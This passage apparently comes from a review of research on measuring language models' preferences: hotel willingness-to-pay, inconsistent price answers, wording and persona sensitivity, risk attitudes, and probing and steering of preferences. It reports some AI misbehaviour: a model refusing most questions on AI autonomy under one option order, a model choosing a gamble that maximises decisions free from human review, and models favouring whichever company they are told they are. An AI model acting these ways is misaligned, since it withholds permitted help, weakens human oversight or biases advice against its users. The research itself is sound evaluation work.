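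For Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, Reusens and colleagues put the features on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The resulting coefficients were 3.09 for the view and −13.25 for the price. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the view, which is either present or absent, and about HK$566 for the price. Converting back to the original units gives the view a value of (3.09/0.5)/(13.25/566), or about HK$264.

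The table shows the results, in Hong Kong dollars, for a user the model knew nothing about. The last column comes from Masiero and colleagues' 2015 study of real guests.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Alcohol in the mini bar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
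| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

These prices at least make sense, in that all three models would pay something for every amenity and preferred cheaper rooms when other things were equal. The logit model explained Gemini's choices very well, GPT-4o's fairly well and Llama's less well. Gemini's prices were also the most stable. When the researchers swapped the order of the rooms in every pair, its price for the view fell from HK$264 to HK$241, while GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365.

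But even Gemini's prices depended heavily on the descriptions. The original prompt said the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut this to a bare mention of access, all three models' willingness to pay for the club fell by roughly half. Adding beautiful boats and sunsets to the description of the harbour view nearly doubled its price for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. A human guest might also pay more after reading about the sunsets, but this dependence on wording is a problem if the aim is to find out what a harbour view is worth to the chooser.

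#### Students and business travellers

Reusens and colleagues then described the user, in one version as a student travelling the world as cheaply as possible. Gemini picked the cheaper room every time, so there were no trade-offs from which to calculate a price. Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room in over 95% of the dilemmas, and the few exceptions produced strange results, such as a negative willingness to pay for a harbour view.

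In another version, the user was a business traveller whose company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable. Estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini. Gemini never agreed to pay HK$92,562, since no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200 and no pair of rooms differed by more than HK$1,600. Willingness to pay for a feature is calculated by dividing its coefficient by the price coefficient. When price barely affects the choices, the price coefficient is close to zero, and dividing by it inflates the estimated value of every other feature.

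When Reusens and colleagues added three past choices in which the business traveller had chosen the more expensive room, Gemini's price coefficient became positive, meaning that, all else equal, it was more likely to choose a room if it cost more. They sensibly treat this as a breakdown of the method. The model may have taken a high price as a sign of comfort.

A good human assistant would spend more freely for a business traveller than for a student, so it isn't a fault when a model does the same. But it affects how we should read the prices in the table. With no information about the user, the model presumably had to guess what an ordinary guest would want, so its "own" price for a harbour view may just be its price for an imaginary guest.

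#### Models with no usable prices

The table covers only models whose fitted prices made sense. Reusens and colleagues also tested four smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Anthropic's Haiku, but left them out of the main analysis. These models tended to pick whichever room came first, and Llama 3.2 3B always did. Some of the logit models fitted to their choices had a positive price coefficient, which implies a preference for paying more, even without any mention of business trips. The logit models also explained little of these choices.

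An evaluator who skipped these checks could easily be misled, because the software will estimate coefficients and divide one by another even if the model's choices didn't depend on what the rooms were like. A model that always takes the first room would do so both for itself and for its client, so the gap between the two would be zero.

### Prices that don't add up

Researchers can also ask a model for prices directly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether the answers agree with one another. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, short descriptions of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. The models then answered two types of question. For an item question, they gave the most that the person would pay for something. For an offer question, they saw two items with their prices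 and gave the change in the second price that would make the person indifferent between them.

Answers to the item questions imply an answer to the offer question. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay at most $300 for a slow flight and $420 for a fast one. The slow flight costs $220, which is $80 below that maximum, and the fast one costs $360, which is $60 below. The fast flight would therefore have to be $20 cheaper for the person to be indifferent between them. If the model, asked directly, answers that the fast flight could cost $30 more before the person was indifferent, its answers contradict each other. A delegate relying on the item questions would book the slow flight, while one relying on the offer question would book the fast one.

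Ford and colleagues asked each model each question 15 times and averaged the answers to reduce the effect of chance variation. For each of nine combinations of product type and personal description, they then gave every item a single dollar value, choosing the values that best fit the averages. For five of the six models, the averages were inconsistent with any set of values in all nine cases. For Qwen 3.6 27B, they were inconsistent in only four, though its fitting errors were not especially small. Its answers may have varied more from one call to the next, which would make inconsistencies harder to detect.

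The remaining errors were modest for flights and apartments, at 1.6% to 6.1% of typical prices, depending on the model. For hotels they were 18.9% to 44.9%. The hotel questions were rather artificial, with ratings from half a star to five stars and prices of $100, $550 or $1,000 a night, so the hotel errors may be a poor guide to errors in ordinary shopping.

Ford and colleagues compared the two types of question and found statistically clear disagreements in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Most of these disagreements were only about the size of the person's preference. But in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, the two types of question clearly pointed to different offers, as in the flight example.

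This is consistent with the earlier findings about coherent rankings. A model could judge that a person values flight A $50 above flight B, B $50 above C, and A only $20 above C. The ranking is transitive, but the amounts are inconsistent, because the first two imply that the person values A $100 above C. A test like the one Mazeika and colleagues ran would not detect this inconsistency.

Ford and colleagues' test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price. This may not hold on a tight budget, since someone who can barely afford a $1,000 room may care more about the last dollar than the first. Some of the hotel errors could come from this assumption. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models do worse than people.

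The errors are still large enough to matter for a loyalty test. Levitt and Syverson found that estate agents sold their own houses for 3.7% more than their clients' houses. An inconsistency of 2% to 6% could hide a gap of that size or create a false one. The risk is greatest when an evaluator obtains the two prices differently, for example by asking the model what it would pay for its own laptop and then watching it haggle over Maria's. Using the same procedure for both laptops should remove some of the error, if it distorts both prices similarly.

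### Whose willingness to pay?

The models that Reusens and colleagues tested chose rooms for a user, and those that Ford and colleagues tested judged what a described person would pay. Both studies show how hard it is to recover prices from a model's answers, but neither shows what a model would choose for itself. The prices that Cedro and colleagues found do not show this either, because the person in the waiting room was again the user.

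An evaluator could rewrite the hotel dilemmas so that the model books a room for itself, but willingness to pay only makes sense if the chooser minds spending money. Hotel guests mind because they could spend the money on something else. A model told to book itself a room may be more like a business traveller whose company pays for everything. Its price coefficient could then be close to zero, and its estimated willingness to pay could be almost any figure. The agent that bought ping-pong balls was in a similar position because it was spending Mikaela's money.

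Some evidence suggests that models treat money as worth having when no user is involved. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum some months later. GPT-4o's answers followed a smooth curve with the same general shape that economists find in people. But GPT-4o had no way to spend the money, and a model trained on human writing could well reproduce the human pattern without having any use for money.

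The hotel experiment suggests a simple check to run before using any such price as a baseline. The evaluator can raise the price of the laptop the model is buying for itself and see whether the model becomes less likely to buy it. If the model buys as readily at $2,000 as at $900, the evaluator has no self-choice price to compare with what the model paid when buying for Maria.

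## Whether the choices survive changes of wording

A model may stop buying a laptop as the price rises and still have no fixed maximum price for it. Suppose an evaluator asks the model whether it would buy the laptop at a series of rising prices, with "buy" listed before "don't buy". She repeats the series 50 times, and the model stops buying at $940 every time. She then lists "don't buy" first and repeats the series another 50 times, and the model stops at $870 every time. The answers within each set are consistent, but the maximum price depends on which option is listed first.

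To find out whether the model has a price for the laptop, the evaluator has to change details that shouldn't matter. She can reverse the options, rephrase the question, ask for a full sentence rather than a letter, or show all the prices together instead of one at a time. Such changes can have large effects. For example, swapping the hotel rooms greatly changed GPT-4o's price for a harbour view.

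### Surveys and cover letters

In 2025 there was good reason to doubt that any model's preferences would survive changes of wording. For *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. One asked how important religion was, with four answers from "very important" to "not at all important". The researchers reversed the order of the answers and, separately, changed whether the model had to reply with a number or the answer's full text. They had set the models to give nearly the same output every time, so repeating a question unchanged would have revealed little.

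The answers of people in 15 countries provide a comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, or about a third of one step on the four-point answer scale. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than this. A researcher who reversed the order of the answer options could therefore have concluded that a model had the values of a different country.

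Besides testing what happens when a model may answer "no preference", Khan and colleagues ran an experiment on hiring. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs of opposed styles, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then rated the letters under varying conditions:

- Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of the six dimensions, with the largest effects in the experiment.
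- Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant also mattered on three.
- Rating the letters one at a time instead of against each other mattered on three, though less.
- Changing the number of points on the scale mattered on five, but the effects were small.

Some of these changes could reasonably affect a choice. A model that has to give reasons may notice things it would otherwise miss, and a job applicant could sensibly judge a letter differently from a hiring manager. The reversed survey answers are better evidence of instability, because moving "very important" to the bottom of the list changes nothing about religion. However, all five models are now old, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances.

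### One gamble in many versions

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at Rethink Priorities tested newer models on a much simpler choice. Each model chose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with even odds of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model faced each of the eleven amounts 50 times. The researchers told each model in the prompt that it was playing a game and should assess which option was better for itself, which makes this a self-choice, although the tokens normally bought nothing.

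From the answers, the researchers estimated a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser values the same as the gamble. They fitted a smooth curve to the share of times the model took each sure amount x:

P(sure amount) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx))

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which this share reaches one half, which is −a/b. Suppose a model always gambles when the sure amount is 7 tokens or less, takes 8 tokens 30% of the time, takes 9 tokens 70% of the time and always takes 10 or more. Its certainty equivalent is about 8.5. Since the gamble pays 10 tokens on average, the model gives up about 1.5 tokens for certainty, which makes it risk-averse. A risk-neutral chooser would have a certainty equivalent of 10, and a risk-seeking one would have a certainty equivalent above 10.

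Mikaelson and colleagues then varied the order of the options, the answer format and whether the model saw the eleven amounts together or separately. They also wrote, by their count, 37 structural variants, which kept the information but changed its form. Some put the options in a table or replaced "50%" with "5 in 10 times", and others rewrote the prompt in the voice of a drill sergeant or a detective novel. There were also 31 semantic variants. One was the unaltered prompt, and most of the others added a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer."

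The table gives the spreads in tokens, and a larger spread means less stability. The first row is the standard deviation for repeated runs of the same prompt. The other rows give the difference between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents, and the two rows marked with an asterisk leave out the most variable fifth of the variants.

| What changed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
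|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.312 |
| Structure or tone* | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.860 |
| Added sentence* | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.907 |
| Order of options | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Amounts together or separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.459 |
| Answer format | 0.185 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.431 |

Mikaelson and colleagues write that Claude Opus 5 is "substantially more stable than the other models", but in their table it is the least stable of the four on every row. The wording is almost certainly a slip, because they define the measures as spreads and later describe the other three models as near-perfectly stable.

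Its results also show why repeating the question isn't enough. With 50 runs, the chance error in Opus 5's certainty equivalent would be only about 0.04 tokens, yet reversing the options moved it by 0.95. Switching between showing the amounts together and showing them separately moved it by 1.459, almost 15% of the gamble's average payoff. That is more than the shift of about 1.1 tokens the same paper reports when Opus 5 chooses for a person instead of itself.

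The order of the options also affected whether a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, answered at all. Mikaelson and colleagues left this model out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. On a question about how many decisions an AI system could make without human review, it refused on 89% of calls when the gamble came first, but on only 1% when the sure option did.

The zeros for the other three models are impressive, but they don't rule out small effects. The sure amounts rise in steps of one token, so a model that always switches between 9 and 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 wherever in that interval its true switching point lies. A change of wording could move that point from 9.1 to 9.9 without changing the table. That shift of 0.8 tokens is 8% of the gamble's average payoff, more than twice the 3.7% gap that Levitt and Syverson found for estate agents.

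### Stability through calculation

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate expected value, the average payoff weighted by the probabilities. For this gamble, it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. A model that picks whichever is larger, this value or the sure amount, will gamble when the sure amount is 9 and decline when it is 11, whether the prompt sounds like a contract or a children's game. If it also takes the sure amount in a tie, its fitted certainty equivalent will be about 9.5.

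OpenAI's models have moved towards this figure as they have become more stable. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed more erratically but also ended up close to risk neutrality. Larger models or better training could explain both the shift and the greater stability, so the fact that they coincide is fairly weak evidence.

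A stronger clue is that earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when the format made calculation easier, either because they wrote out their reasoning before answering or because they saw all the sure amounts together.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, provide independent support. They gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, and the models fell into two groups: reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, and conversational models. Among the leading models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent who always maximises expected payoff, while the correlations for conversational models were below 0.5. Reversing the options, or describing gains as losses, had little effect on the reasoning models' choices but a large effect on those of the conversational models.

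Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of this difference. For example, the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5 7B behaved like a conversational model, while a version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, such as fifteen payments of $100 and five of nothing. Every leading model then moved away from maximising expected payoff, though the reasoning models generally moved much less. We would expect this if models calculate when they can, because such a list makes the calculation harder.

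The explanation can't be that older models were unable to do the arithmetic. In a separate comparison of older and newer models, Mikaelson and colleagues had two other AI models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value. All but three of the models compared had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these cases, and the stated value was rarely wrong. Older models calculated it but more often chose against it because of something in the scenario. Even when the GPT models followed expected value, the share of replies that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. As Mikaelson and colleagues warn, a model's written reasoning may not show how it really decided. But if it is a fair guide, newer models differ mainly in following the calculation.

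### What a calculated answer leaves out

If that is right, the stability of GPT-5.6 Sol's choices is very little evidence about its preferences. A pocket calculator always gives the same answer to 0.5 × 20, but that doesn't mean it has a risk-neutral attitude to gambling.

In one of the realistic scenarios that Mikaelson and colleagues wrote, an AI system could have a guaranteed 34 of every 100 decisions free from human review, or take an even chance of 80 or 10. In a sample reply, Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and chose it because 45 is more than 34. Nothing in the scenario indicated that more independence was better, but Gemini treated the number as something to maximise, much as it would have done with tokens.

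On the dispositional view, always choosing the larger expected number is probably itself a preference, since it is a stable disposition that responds to the options. But this preference doesn't determine how much a laptop is worth to the model. The model can compare 9 tokens with a 50% chance of 20 tokens by multiplying, because both are amounts of the same thing, but it can't compare a laptop with $950 this way without a dollar value for the laptop. If the evaluator supplies one, such as $1,000, the model can do the calculation, but its answer then reflects her number.

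So the stability in the table may disappear when a model chooses what to buy. The price that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model in the same family as Gemini 3.8 Flash, put on a harbour view stayed stable when the rooms were listed in the opposite order, but not when the view was described more attractively. An evaluator who tested only the order of the rooms would have thought that price was reliable.

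#### Thresholds and missing values

Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar contrast among scenarios in which models were risk-averse. In some, a bad outcome crossed an explicit threshold with a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. In others, a bad outcome only meant less of something, such as revenue or trips, and the model had to judge for itself how much that mattered.

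Mikaelson and colleagues measured how far the certainty equivalent moved when they changed the wording, as a share of the range of sure amounts on offer. It moved by 0.01 to 0.06 in three scenarios with thresholds, and by 0.15 to 0.24 in three where the model had to supply the value. Before the wording changed, the models were about equally far from maximising expected value in both groups, so calculation alone can't explain the difference. They tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the scenario leaves it only one reasonable rule to follow, whether that rule is "never let the bridge close" or "maximise the expected number of tokens".

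Six scenarios is a small sample, and some of the instability is reasonable. In certain cases, including one about farm policy, most of the change in answers came from adding an instruction to maximise a particular quantity. That instruction supplies a value the scenario had left open, so a sensible agent should change its answer. Still, the suggestion fits the other results well, and it counts against a self-choice baseline.

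Suppose Maria needs a laptop that runs a particular design program, costs no more than $1,000 and arrives by Friday. These requirements act as thresholds that may keep the model's choice steady through many rewordings. If the model buys a laptop for itself, nothing bad happens when the screen is small or the battery dies at noon, so it has to supply nearly all the values. If sensible prices run from $600 to $1,400, a shift of 0.15 to 0.24 of that range would be $120 to $192. The self-choice baseline could therefore be much less stable than the purchase it is used to judge, and testing rewordings only on Maria's purchase would not reveal that instability.

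### From $10 to $10 million

Calculation doesn't fully explain the newer models' behavior. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles in dollars, with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble had even odds of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, so the largest paid either $5 million or $15 million. The sure amounts rose in steps of 2.5% of the expected value, finer than in the token experiment. The prompt stated the expected value, so the model didn't have to calculate it.

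The table shows roughly how much of the expected value four frontier models gave up for certainty.

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would take a sure $7.6 million over a gamble worth $10 million on average. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

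Becoming more cautious as stakes rise looks more like a preference than calculating expected value does, since the model has the expected value available and still turns the gamble down. People also tend to become more cautious, and they have good reason to. The first $5 million would change most people's lives far more than the next $10 million. But this reason doesn't apply to a model that can't spend the money. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the pattern appears. They suggest that the models may be reproducing human behaviour from their training data, or that later training has taught them to be careful when a lot is at stake.

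A baseline measured for one amount of money may not hold for another. An evaluator could find that GPT-5.6 Sol is risk-neutral over $10 and then wrongly call it timid when it turns down a gamble in a client's $10 million contract. It might have been just as cautious if she had asked it to choose for itself with $10 million at stake. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude in an appendix that certainty equivalents from lists of choices like these are not a reliable way to profile a model's attitude to risk.

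### People are inconsistent too

People also choose differently depending on how the options are described, and often seem to work out what they want while answering. Economists still compare what estate agents do for themselves with what they do for clients, so it may seem unfair to reject a model's choices as a baseline for the same reason.

Human risk preferences are unstable. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated the reliability of each type of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. Reliability averaged 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks and 0.60 for questions about how often they do risky things, such as smoking. For behavioural tasks, including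 choices between gambles, it was only 0.25. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a correlation of 0.8 between two sittings as a sign of a reliable measure.

Whether someone counts as a risk-taker also depends on the measure. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation between measures of just 0.17. Still, something stable seems to underlie them. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* uses a general score for risk preference drawn from 39 measures. When 106 people took the tests again six months later, the correlation between their old and new scores was 0.85, higher than for any single behavioural task.

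We can't compare these figures directly with the spreads for Claude Opus 5, because a correlation measures whether the same people remain the more cautious ones, while a spread measures how far one chooser moves. If everyone in a group became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation could still be perfect. The study by Ge and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because people and models faced the same gambles. The order of the options and the framing as gains or losses affected people much less than they affected the conversational models. The reasoning models were affected even less than people, but apparently because they calculated.

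The comparison between estate agents and their clients can hold despite a lot of human inconsistency because it requires only that the agent prefer a higher price for his house to a lower one. He will prefer the higher price however the question is worded, even if his answer about whether he would take $8 or $9 in place of a gamble changes from one month to the next. Nobody has shown that a model has a similarly robust preference when it buys a laptop for itself.

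The other difference is that changing the beneficiary for a language model usually requires changing the wording. An estate agent's own house is his whatever anyone writes about it. An odd phrase in a buyer's email may affect how he negotiates, but such phrases turn up in clients' sales too, so over thousands of sales their effects should largely cancel out. A language model's laptop, by contrast, is usually its own only because the prompt says so. Some studies of people, such as the survey of physicians by Ubel and colleagues, have a similar weakness.

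An evaluator can reduce the problem by writing perhaps thirty versions of each prompt. If the versions that say "for yourself" produce prices from $860 to $960, and those that say "for Maria" produce prices from $850 to $950, a typical difference of $10 is poor evidence of disloyalty. If the two ranges don't overlap, the order of the options and the tone of the prompt probably don't explain the difference. But every self-choice prompt has to tell the model that the laptop is for itself, and those words may change which character the model plays.

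## How personas and assigned identities change preferences

Changing a model's character would not affect the baseline if the new character had the same preferences as the old one. For example, a model bargaining in the voice of a sad cowboy could still pay exactly what it would have paid as a plain assistant. So an evaluator needs to know whether any of a model's preferences stay the same when its character changes.

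Gilg and colleagues studied this in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed each model two tasks at a time and had it choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks mixed real users' requests with competition maths problems and harmful requests, such as how to bribe employees into leaking secrets. They then used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit a utility to each task.

### Finding a preference inside the model

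As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A linear probe is a formula that tries to predict something from these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the activations at the end of the task description. The researchers choose the weights and the constant b to bring the predictions as close as possible to the fitted utilities. The formula is so simple that it can only work if the activations already contain the information in a fairly direct form.

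Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe to 4,000 tasks and tested it on 1,000 others. Its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. If a model prefers maths tasks, a probe could do well just by detecting that a task involves maths. To check this, they left out one topic at a time, fitted the probe to the remaining topics, and predicted the utilities of the tasks they had left out. The correlations fell only to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen. A probe fitted to a separate program's representation of what a text is about did worse for both models.

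They also used the weights to influence Gemma's choices through a technique called steering. They added the list of weights to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time under the strongest steering against it and about 99% under the strongest steering in its favour. Steering with a random list of the same size had no effect.

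The researchers chose the layer and the range of strengths after seeing some results, so the exact figures probably overstate the effect. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the project, reported only a weak effect from steering Gemma. Still, a swing from 1% to 99% is too large to be explained by a favourable choice of settings, especially when random pushes have no effect. The bigger limitation is that the same technique did not work on Qwen.

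### One way of valuing, many sets of values

The Assistant in these experiments is Gemma with no persona prompt. The researchers compared it with six characters, creating each by placing a paragraph of instructions before the task: a mathematician who loves proofs, a strategist who craves power, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, an evil man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake.

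The characters' preferences differed widely. The two most similar characters, the mathematician and the strategist, had utilities that correlated at only 0.51, and the evil persona's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146. Gilg and colleagues chose these characters from a larger set because their preferences differed, so the figures don't show how much two typical characters differ. But they do show that Gemma doesn't rank these tasks the same way under every prompt.

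The researchers then applied the probe they had fitted to the Assistant to the other characters' activations. The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities, compared with −0.146 for the Assistant's own utilities. If the probe had only learned to recognise what the Assistant likes, its correlation should also have been near −0.146. In all 42 combinations of fitting a probe to one of the seven characters and testing it on another, the probe predicted the second character's utilities better than the first character's utilities did.

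Gemma seems to represent how much its current character values a task in a place that is partly shared between characters, but the value it represents there depends on the character. Similarly, two dog show judges might write their marks in the same column of a score sheet, though one gives high marks to poodles and the other to bulldogs. Anyone who knows which column to read can tell what either judge likes.

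A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, compared with about 75% for the Assistant's own. Steering carried over much better. Across the six characters, steering with the Assistant's weights moved how often they chose a task from about 5% to about 95% on average.

Gilg and colleagues found no clear preference that persists under every persona. They used the probes' errors to test whether an underlying Assistant pulls each character's choices slightly towards its own. When they fitted a probe to one character and tested it on another, the predictions leaned towards the first character's preferences, with an average correlation of 0.674, compared with 0.375 for the Assistant's. After they accounted for both characters, the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences most. The Assistant's came second, about level with Aura's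 and the strategist's.

This search covered only choices between tasks. None of them involved owning or spending anything, so the search could have missed a constant preference for money or for light laptops.

Even the shared machinery may be limited to some models or some kinds of persona. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of describing one in the prompt, the Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, a probe fitted to the ordinary model also worked on characters that other researchers had trained into it. It isn't clear whether the difference comes from model size, the kind of training or something else.

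### Is the persona just obeying its prompt?

A sceptic could say that these results show instruction-following rather than preferences. Gemma was prompted to be a man who enjoys cruelty, so it chose cruel tasks, and perhaps the probe only detects which task best fits the instructions.

Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make a character act against its prompt. When they added the probe's weights to the words of a harmless task, Damien Kross chose that task. If the weights stood for "do what your persona prompt says", adding them anywhere should have pushed him towards the harmful task. They also point out that they fitted the probe without any persona prompt, so it had no such instructions to learn from.

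Another test used prompts to give the model preferences that conflicted on a single task, such as loving cheese but finding maths tedious when the task was a maths problem about cheese. These instructions don't determine how much the model should want to do the task, but changes in the probe's predictions still correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

These replies answer the simple version of the objection well, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't rule out every version. For example, the weights might make a task more prominent to the model rather than more attractive.

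For an evaluator, though, it makes little difference whether Damien Kross likes cruelty or is obeying an instruction to like it, because in either case a self-choice baseline measured under one prompt may be wrong under another. For example, telling a model "You adore cheese" made it more likely to choose tasks about cheese.

### Favouring whichever model it is told it is

A prompt can change a model's preferences even if it doesn't describe any tastes. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models. In the basic experiment, they gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked it to write one of them after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. A model with no favourite should score about 50%, and one that always matched its own name with pleasant words and its rival's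 with unpleasant words would score 100%.

On its website, GPT-4o strongly favoured GPT. This favouritism disappeared when the researchers used the model through the API, which supplies no system prompt (the instructions a company places before every conversation). They suspected that the website's system prompt told the model it was ChatGPT, so they added their own system prompt line, which sometimes named the true model and sometimes the rival.

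The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT.

| Condition | GPT against Claude | GPT against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 90.1% | 98.4% |
| Programming interface, no identity given | 51.3% | 52.7% |
| Told that it was ChatGPT | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| Told that it was the rival | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference was harder to reverse. Its score against Claude fell from 89.5% to 11.8% when the prompt identified it as Claude, but its score against GPT fell only from 98.9% to 55.6%, which is roughly neutral. The effect also appeared when the prompt named an invented model, Kingo, which neither model could have learned about in training.

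Lehr and colleagues then asked the models for advice on hiring and on buying software. In one case, a job candidate had praised one AI model and been dismissive of another. GPT-4o rated the candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale and the one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When it was told that it was Gemini, it rated them 5.05 and 5.12. Across ratings of candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their supposed identity in 20 of 24 tests. The differences were mostly under a quarter of a point, and both models are now old.

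A small shift like this could still affect a purchase. Suppose Maria's delegate has to choose between two similar laptops, one with a year of ChatGPT included and the other with a year of Gemini. The delegate may recommend the first if its system prompt begins "You are ChatGPT", and a retailer could sway it towards the second by editing that line.

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models weren't merely playing a role, because instructions to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced the favouritism. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, since an actor playing a loyal employee stays in the role when told to be fair. A more interesting result is that, with no identity in the prompt, both models paired words like "me" with pleasant words and words like "them" with unpleasant ones.

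A model may keep a tendency to favour whatever counts as "me" across personas, but one line of text can redirect that tendency, and speaking well of itself doesn't imply any price for a laptop. An estate agent's wish to do well for himself can't be redirected that way, and it gives him a reason to hold out for a higher price.

### What training leaves behind

Prompts don't always override the effects of training. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to answer like either the "thinking" or the "feeling" type in a popular personality questionnaire, then prompted them to answer like the opposite type. In 73.9% of 138 comparisons, the model's behaviour still differed from the original model's in the direction of its training. The prompt reversed the difference in the other 26.1%.

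A difference counts as surviving even if little of it is left. In one task, the model chose between a slot machine with one recorded result and another with three. Llama 3.2 3B originally picked the less-tried machine 74.3% of the time, and "feeling" training cut this to 31.3%. A "thinking" prompt raised it to 66.3%, undoing about four fifths of the change. With gambles, the same prompt more than reversed the effect of training. The original model took the riskier gamble 54.5% of the time and the trained model 69.7%, but with the prompt the trained model took it only 24.4% of the time.

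Training can also change choices that the training examples never mention. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained ten open models on about 340 short replies to everyday events, such as a late bus. In each version, the replies came from someone with one of six beliefs: that they were worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable.

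In the main tests, the trained models chose among prepared replies to each situation instead of writing their own, which affects how we should read the results. The researchers computed the probability that the model assigned to each word, or part of a word, in every reply, and counted the reply with the highest average log-probability as the model's choice. On a questionnaire with six replies per situation, random choice would select the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time. After training, models picked the reply for their own belief 31% to 41% of the time, even on kinds of question that the training had not covered.

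Wu and colleagues also tested bargaining, which bears more directly on delegates. They expected that a model trained to believe it was worthless would claim a smaller share than one trained to believe it was worthy. It did, but only by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Across all three pairs of beliefs, the differences ranged from 0.4 to 2.0 points in size, and one was in the opposite direction. If a buyer and a seller divide $200, a 2-point difference is $4.

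The models didn't actually bargain with anyone, because the researchers again scored prepared responses. Another measure from the same task moved much more. Models trained to believe they were capable were 18 to 26 points more likely to accept an unfavourable division than those trained to believe they were incapable, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted for negative beliefs. An evaluator who measured only the share claimed would conclude that training barely affected bargaining and miss the large difference in acceptances.

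The shifts on the questionnaire also persisted without the prompt used in training. They kept 44% to 88% of their size when the models had no system prompt or one that said "You are a helpful assistant". But the models did not have very settled views of themselves before training. In six of the ten models, the belief they chose most often changed with the system prompt.

### Naming the chooser

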